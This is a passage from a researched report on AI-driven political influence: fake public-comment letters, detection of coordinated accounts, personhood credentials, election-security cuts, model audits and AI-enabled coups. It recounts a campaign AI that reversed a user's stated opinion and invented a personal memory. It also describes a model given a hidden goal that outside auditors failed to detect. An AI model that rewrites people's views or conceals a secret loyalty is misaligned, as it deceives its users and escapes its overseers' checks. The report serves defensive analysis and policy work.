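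CiviClick's account is plausible. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* quotes an interview in which Clevinger said the company had contacted more than half a million people from its database of advocates. If all 20,000 emails were genuine, about 4% of those people responded. That is more than the roughly 1% who wrote two or more messages to Chen and colleagues' chatbot, but people on a list of advocates are easier to persuade to act than strangers who see an advert.

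Ten people in the San Francisco Bay Area made a similar complaint, telling the San Francisco Chronicle that they had not sent emails in their names opposing air-quality rules. The emails came through Speak4, another platform that advertises its use of AI, for a group organised by a local business association. Its members include Chevron, though that does not show that Chevron paid for the emails. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the supposed senders had not written them. CiviClick had worked on that campaign too. None of these checks could show whether AI wrote the emails.

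### How letters may sway officials

Officials cannot survey the public about every rule, so they often treat letters as a sign of what people think. California state senator Christopher Cabaldon told Planning Magazine that the system relies on the effort commenting takes, because that effort shows that people care. If software removes the effort, 20,000 letters are much weaker evidence of how strongly anyone feels.

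The Southern California board usually receives fewer than ten comments on an item, so 20,000 must have looked like widespread public opposition. Even if each had come from a different resident, the senders would make up only about 0.1% of the district's population. Elected board members might still worry about losing those residents' votes. Other members may already have opposed the rules and used the emails as justification, in which case the emails did not change how they voted.

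People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the decision. Klink said that they "made a massive difference", but he said so in a sponsored article promoting his work. Board members had plenty of other reasons to vote no. Nearly 40 local governments opposed the rules, according to Klink, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge them in court. Janet Nguyen, a board member who voted against the rules, said they would raise the cost of household appliances.

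The campaign would have needed to sway only two people, though, because the rules would have passed if two of the seven opponents had voted for them. An election campaign might have to persuade thousands of voters to get the same result. The board sent the proposals back to a committee and can return to them, so the campaign may have won a delay rather than lasting control.

### Assisted and invented opinions

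A person who struggles to write formal English may use AI to explain a sincere objection to a new road. This makes public consultation fairer, because officials hear from someone they would otherwise have missed. AI use becomes a problem when the software, or whoever runs it, also supplies the opinion.

In August 2026, an archival film producer tested a website run by Neighbors for Strong Communities. The group was urging Californians to write to their Attorney General, who was suing to stop Paramount's takeover of Warner Bros. Discovery. The producer typed a message thanking the Attorney General for working to block the merger. According to an account in The Contrarian, the site's AI turned the message into a letter urging him to drop his opposition, and added an invented memory of struggling to find work.

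One test cannot show how often this happens, and users could review a letter before sending it, but an assistant that reverses what someone has just written is not helping them express their opinion. Tanner Kelly, who co-founded both the group and the company that supplied its AI, calls the letters "AI-assisted" and says the campaign is independent of Paramount, but he would not say who pays for it.

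The table sets out how these cases differ, including whether a check like the one in Southern California would catch them.

| How the letter came about | Does the named person hold the opinion? | Would they say they sent it? |
|---|---|---|
| They wrote it, and AI improved the wording | Yes | Yes |
| A campaign persuaded them, and AI wrote it for them | Yes, though they may have heard only one side | Yes |
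| AI changed their opinion or invented an experience, and they sent it without reading it closely | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Someone used their name without asking | Possibly | No |
| Someone invented them | No such person | No one would reply |

Asking people whether they sent a letter would catch forged names but miss the case in the third row. To catch that case, staff would also have to ask what the person thinks of the proposal and whether the experience in the letter happened. Someone who had picked up an opinion from the AI's draft, as some people did in the writing experiments, might still pass.

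## Evidence on detection, disclosure and other countermeasures

Contacting the people named on a batch of letters is a simple countermeasure that works late in the sequence, after the letters have reached the officials who will decide. Most other countermeasures act at earlier steps, and a few act at the last step.

| Measure | Step it interrupts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers ban suspicious customers | Content produced | Open-weight models that operators run themselves |
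| Platforms detect coordinated accounts or ask for proof that a person holds an account | People reached | Real people whom someone has paid or deceived |
| Outsiders inspect an assistant's instructions, audit models and study platform data | Beliefs or behaviour changed | Slant that outsiders lack the access to find |
| Laws require labels on adverts and the names of donors | Beliefs or behaviour changed, and decisions changed | Influence without an advert or a reported payment |
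| Officials check who sent letters | Decisions changed | Opinions that software supplied to a willing sender |
| Governments use several AI suppliers and share access to advanced AI | Lasting control | A slant that all the suppliers share |

### Detecting accounts that act together

Coordination detectors estimate how unlikely it is that accounts would behave so similarly by chance. Suppose 10,000 links circulate on a platform and two accounts each share 20 of them at random. The chance that they have at least five links in common is about one in 3.5 billion. If an investigator already suspected those two accounts, such a match would be strong evidence of coordination. But a million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, about 140 of which would match this closely by chance.

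Real users don't choose links at random, and many can share the same content without coordinating. For example, football fans share clips of the same goal, and protesters share the same video of an arrest. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) calls this organic synchronization and says that distinguishing it from deliberate coordination is essential.

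Detection also produces many false alarms when fake accounts are rare. Suppose that 1% of 1,000,000 accounts are fake, and a test catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 2% of real users. It flags 9,000 fake accounts and 19,800 real ones, so only 31% of the flagged accounts are fake. A platform that deleted every flagged account would remove more than twice as many real accounts as fake ones.

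A second test with the same error rates, run only on the flagged accounts, would leave 8,100 fakes and 396 real users. More than 95% of the accounts still flagged would then be fake. This works only if the two tests make different mistakes, and both might mistake a retired activist who posts slogans all day for a fake.

*Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022) found that Botometer, an older tool that many researchers had used to count bots on Twitter, classified 12% of Nobel laureates as bots. Its error rate on members of the US Congress had earlier fallen from 47% to 0.4%, apparently because its developers had added such accounts to its training data as examples of humans. A detector's accuracy on accounts in its training data is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on other accounts.

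Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) ran a more informative test in *TeleTwin*. They took real posts from 195 public Telegram channels covering the conflicts in Gaza and Iran, then added fictional campaigns written by a language model, which they never published. They knew exactly which channels were fake, which researchers studying a real platform almost never know.

Their best detector compared the meaning of posts, so it could match two posts that made the same point in different languages. It scored each pair of channels as

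c / √(n₁ × n₂)

where c is the number of matching pairs of posts, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of original posts on each channel. For example, two news channels with 200 posts each and 20 matches score 0.1, while two campaign channels with 14 posts each and four matches score 0.29. Without the division, the news channels would look more suspicious, simply because they publish so much about the same events.

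When each fake channel pushed its message four times a day, the detector could catch 80% of the fake channels while wrongly flagging at most 0.3% of the real ones. In one of the quietest campaigns, with ten fake channels pushing their message once a day, it had to wrongly flag 16.6% of the real channels to catch the same share, which meant roughly 32 false alarms for eight correct ones.

The rate of false alarms also differed between groups. In the quiet campaign, the detector wrongly flagged 27% of channels aligned with Iran, 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels, and no Israeli ones. A simpler detector that compared wording made the opposite kind of error during the June 2025 war, flagging five of the eight Israeli channels (62.5%). That is a small sample, but the pattern makes sense because channels that relay the same news agencies or official statements look alike even if nobody coordinates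 them.

This supports the objection that detection can be used against real movements. A government that wanted to discredit a protest could point to a high coordination score, and the protesters would struggle to prove they had acted independently. Antonakaki and Ioannidis recommend that platforms measure errors separately for each community and have people review the results. Schroeder and colleagues would add public audits and require companies to disclose promptly when they flag an account, while allowing for false alarms. These safeguards would make misuse easier to notice, though they depend on auditors the government does not control.

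Schroeder and colleagues also suggest testing detectors on simulated platforms full of AI agents. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis tried this, every detector failed, because the simulated channels resembled each other about 40 times as much as real ones did. Simulations may therefore be a poor substitute for real data. Campaigns on real platforms could likewise become harder to detect if more ordinary users let AI write their posts.

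Detection is even weaker in languages that AI developers and platforms have neglected. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines Mali and Ethiopia, argues that a shortage of training data may hold back automated campaigns in African languages but also weakens moderation and fact-checking.

### Proof that an account belongs to a person

A platform could ask users to prove that they are people instead of looking for fake accounts. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to do this without revealing anyone's name. An issuer, such as a government that already gives each resident a tax number, gives each person at most one digital credential. When someone joins a forum, their phone uses the credential to produce a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The forum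 learns that the user holds a valid credential and sees a pseudonym that works only there. It can limit each person to one account and keep out anyone it has banned, but neither the forum nor the issuer can trace what the person does elsewhere.

Such a limit would make it much harder to invent a majority. An operator who wanted a quarter of the accounts in a forum with 1,000 real members would need credentials from about 334 people. But a credential proves only that a person holds the account. The employees of the Social Research Center and the TikTok personalities whom Build American AI's agencies approached are real people, so they would all qualify for one.

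The loss of privacy depends on how the issuer checks that nobody registers twice. World, a project that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, scans people's irises. To recognise someone who has registered before, such a system has to compare each new scan with information from earlier ones. BayLDA (2024), the Bavarian data protection authority, saw fundamental risks in this use of biometric data. Once it is final, its decision, BayLDA (2025), requires the Worldcoin Foundation to erase iris codes that it collected between July 2023 and December 2024 and still stores for such comparisons. Spain's regulator issued a warning in February 2026, days before World planned to resume scanning in Barcelona. PPC Land (2026) notes that the warning was a precaution, not a finding that anyone had broken the law.

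Identity checks may also silence dissidents. Someone who criticises a violent government needs to be sure that it cannot discover their name. Schroeder and colleagues also point out that millions of people online have no official identification. Adler and colleagues reply that their credentials would preserve anonymity and that people could choose between issuers. This answers the technical problem well, but it is less reassuring in a country where the government is the only issuer, because the government could refuse credentials to its critics and frightened people may not trust cryptography that they cannot check.

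Reddit takes a narrower approach under rules announced in March 2026. It labels permitted automated accounts and asks for proof that a user is human only when an account behaves suspiciously, which it expects to be rare, according to Biometric Update. Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* reports that the company prefers outside services that would not tell it who the user is. Under these rules, the 19,800 real users flagged in the base-rate example would face a check instead of losing their accounts. This makes false alarms much less harmful, but the check still has to work for people without a recent phone or official papers.

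### An independent observatory

Much of what the public knows about covert campaigns comes from companies that investigate their own services. Schroeder and colleagues propose an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, non-profits and international bodies that would agree on standards of evidence and publish verified reports. Approved researchers could study sensitive data in protected systems, and journalists and whistleblowers could supply evidence missing from that data. A separate international body could investigate serious cases that cross borders.

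An observatory could also help estimate how many operations go undetected. The method based on overlap between two companies' lists fails if one company tipped off the other, and an observatory could record who found each case first. But it would depend on companies to share their data, and platforms have a reason to withhold it, since fake accounts can inflate the engagement figures that bring in advertising money. Schroeder and colleagues therefore suggest financial pressure, such as removing noncompliant platforms from app stores or advertising markets.

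### Weaker cooperation before the 2026 midterms

In the United States, federal agencies used to do part of an observatory's job by collecting intelligence on foreign campaigns and warning states and companies. During the 2020 election, for example, they identified Iranian attempts to influence voters. *Trump admin tries to rebuild election security infrastructure it gutted* (Sneed, Lyngaas and Perez, 2026) reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) turned that intelligence into warnings election officials could act on, while the officials' reports helped the government understand what the Iranians were doing.

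The second Trump administration dismantled much of this system. Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's foreign influence task force, according to Newsday. The Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026) reports that CISA lost about a third of its staff and that the State Department closed its centre for countering foreign propaganda. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates US intelligence, cut more than 500 people and scaled back its Foreign Malign Influence Center.

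The Record reports that Republicans who supported scaling back the centre argued that its work suppressed conservatives' speech. Officials also disputed that the cuts had left elections unprotected. An ODNI spokesperson told Defense One (2026) that the office's briefings matched those of earlier election years. By late April 2026, the military and intelligence team that had countered foreign interference in every general and midterm election since 2020 was apparently still inactive. *US cyber team hasn’t been activated yet to protect midterm elections* (Lyngaas, 2026) adds that the agencies involved said they were continuing similar work by other means.

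CISA published its election security plan 40 days before the vote. The plan contained no specific assessment of threats from Russia, Iran or China, according to the Los Angeles Times article *40 days to midterms, election officials say new U.S. cyber plan comes* (2026). States paid for replacements, and Minnesota expected to spend about $250,000 on private security tests. Those tests protect computer systems such as voter databases, so they do little against a fake news story. State officials told Sneed and colleagues that they could not reproduce the nationwide picture federal agencies had assembled.

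States also had less reason to trust federal agencies. In January 2026, the FBI seized ballots from the 2020 election in Fulton County, Georgia. A week later, it sent state officials a routine invitation to discuss election security, and some were suspicious, according to *States’ mistrust of Trump’s fraud crusade could hinder fight against foreign influence* (Lyngaas and Perez, 2026). Two days before the midterms, Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026) quoted CNN's judgement that channels for warning election officials were "at their weakest since the 2016 vote".

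Cooperation with companies had broken down before. Lawfare reports that by November 2023, at least two technology companies had not heard from the FBI's task force for months. A later Lawfare article says contact resumed in 2024. In October 2026, *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described weakening cooperation with both states and industry.

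Government contact with platforms raises a reasonable free-speech concern, because a platform may treat a warning as an order to delete posts. The Justice Department's inspector general (DOJ OIG) saw no apparent constitutional problem in sharing information about foreign threats, but thought one could arise from how officials communicate it. Agencies could keep sharing warnings, publish them afterwards, and let the platform decide what to do about the posts.

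The effect of the cuts is unclear. A university and two private firms linked the false Talarico video to a Russian operation without relying on the federal system. US intelligence agencies concluded that foreign efforts appeared minimal, but a government will probably find fewer such efforts if it puts less work into looking for them. The closed teams had focused on foreign governments. They could have helped expose a private firm working for one, but probably would not have investigated an American contractor hired by an American company.

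### Finding slant in assistants and feeds

Published system prompts, such as Grok's, let outsiders check whether a company has told its chatbot to take a side, but they would not reveal a slant that came from training.

Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describe an experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked teams of auditors to find it. Auditors who could examine the weights and training data found the goal, but a team that could only question the model did not. Most outside auditors can also only question a model, so their failure to find a secret loyalty is weak evidence that it has none.

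Government evaluators with deeper access to models would have good reason to look for loyalty to a company or a foreign state, but less reason to look for loyalty to their own superiors. Dillingham and colleagues note that the US executive branch also awards AI contracts, controls export licences for chips and can bring competition cases. A developer might therefore slant its model to please officials without being told to.

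They propose that Congress create its own technical team to test the models that government offices use and publish the results where possible. This partly answers the objection that governments may abuse oversight, because a president would find it harder to influence auditors who do not work for him, though a legislature can be partisan too. Independent researchers could repeat some tests on the commercial versions of the same models.

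Detecting small effects can take surveys of millions of people, but for feeds, access to platform records would solve much of this problem. Researchers can use the records to see which posts the feed showed people. If 100 million users each see 100 posts a day, the feed produces 10 billion displays daily, so researchers could compare samples of many millions of displays without surveying anyone. They still wouldn't learn whether the posts changed people's minds.

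The EU's Digital Services Act provides some of this access. It requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess risks to elections and public debate, pay for a yearly independent audit and keep a public archive of adverts. Researchers approved by national regulators can request internal data to study these risks. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover.

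In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act for obstructing researchers, keeping a faulty advert archive, and using blue checkmarks that could mislead users about who was behind an account. The fine shows that the EU will enforce the Act, although a company can still pay a fine and keep its data closed. The Act was written for platforms and search engines, so it covers a chatbot only if regulators treat it as one of these.

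A California law on advanced AI that came into force in January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they use outside assessors. It does not require them to hire an auditor. The law defines catastrophic risk in terms of deaths and major financial damage from causes such as weapons and cyberattacks, so a chatbot that quietly favoured one political party would fall outside the definition.

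### Labels, deepfake laws and donor rules

The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied since October 2025, requires political adverts to name their sponsor and whoever ultimately controls the sponsor, and to come with information about their cost and any targeting. The regulation covers paid attempts to influence legislation as well as elections, so it would probably cover deals like those that Build American AI's agencies offered. It also bars sponsors from outside the EU in the three months before an election or referendum.

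Google and Meta stopped accepting political adverts in the EU before the regulation took effect, and said it was too complex. Their withdrawal removed one paid way to reach voters, for honest campaigns as well as secretive ones. It did not affect campaigns that rely on unpaid posts, or the platform owners' control over what their feeds promote.

More than half of US states have laws on deepfakes in elections. Some require labels, and others ban certain deceptive content shortly before a vote. A 2019 Texas law makes it a crime to publish a deepfake video within 30 days of an election to influence the result. The false Talarico video appeared two weeks before election day, but even if it met the law's definition, Texas would have trouble prosecuting an operator in Russia. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down two such laws in California, one because it conflicted with the federal law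 that protects platforms from liability for users' posts, and the other because it violated the right to free speech.

People may also ignore labels. In the ebook experiment, a warning and "Sponsored" labels made people better at identifying the sponsored books but barely changed how often they chose one. Labels could still help a journalist or a rival trace who is paying. Schroeder and colleagues propose "AI shields", which would label posts likely to come from a swarm and let users hide them. Hiding a post would probably do more than labelling it, but a real person whose posts were wrongly flagged would then lose their audience.

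A label on an advert helps viewers little if they don't recognise the name on it. A viewer who read "Paid for by Think Big" would not learn that AI investors had funded an advert about Donald Trump. In 2022, Arizona's voters approved a law that requires groups spending heavily on campaign media to name the original source of donations above $5,000, even if the money passed through other organisations. A rule like this would reveal the donors behind a non-profit, but revealing a super PAC's payments through shell companies would require a separate rule about suppliers.

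Opponents of donor disclosure argue that people who support unpopular causes may face harassment. Arizona's disclosure threshold partly answers this objection by leaving small donors anonymous. Secrecy is harder to defend for someone who gives millions, because one donor of that size can affect which laws legislators are willing to propose.

### Several suppliers and shared access

The proposals in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* address the last step, lasting control. The paper recommends that developers share powerful AI capabilities with several independent institutions, so that no small group has them to itself. A parliament could then examine a minister's plans with AI as capable as the minister's own. The paper also recommends that governments buy AI for their armed forces from more than one supplier, and that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

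Nobody has tested these measures against an attempted coup, so the case for them rests on argument. The US government already uses several AI suppliers for office work. Dillingham and colleagues report that it signed agreements for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in August 2025. But if each department uses only one of them, nobody compares its answers with another model's.

Consulting several assistants is also a weaker check if they make the same mistakes. By the earlier formula for correlated opinions, three assistants whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 provide only as much information as 1.5 independent ones, or 2.5 if the correlation is 0.1. Developers train on much of the same web text, so a government would have to measure how often its suppliers' assistants err together instead of assuming that different companies' assistants give independent advice.

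Sharing an AI system is risky because one that can find weaknesses in an opponent's plans may also be able to find them in a power station's software. Developers could limit this risk by giving access to courts, legislative committees and approved auditors without releasing the model to the public. Without technical staff of their own, those institutions would have to ask the developer what its system can do.
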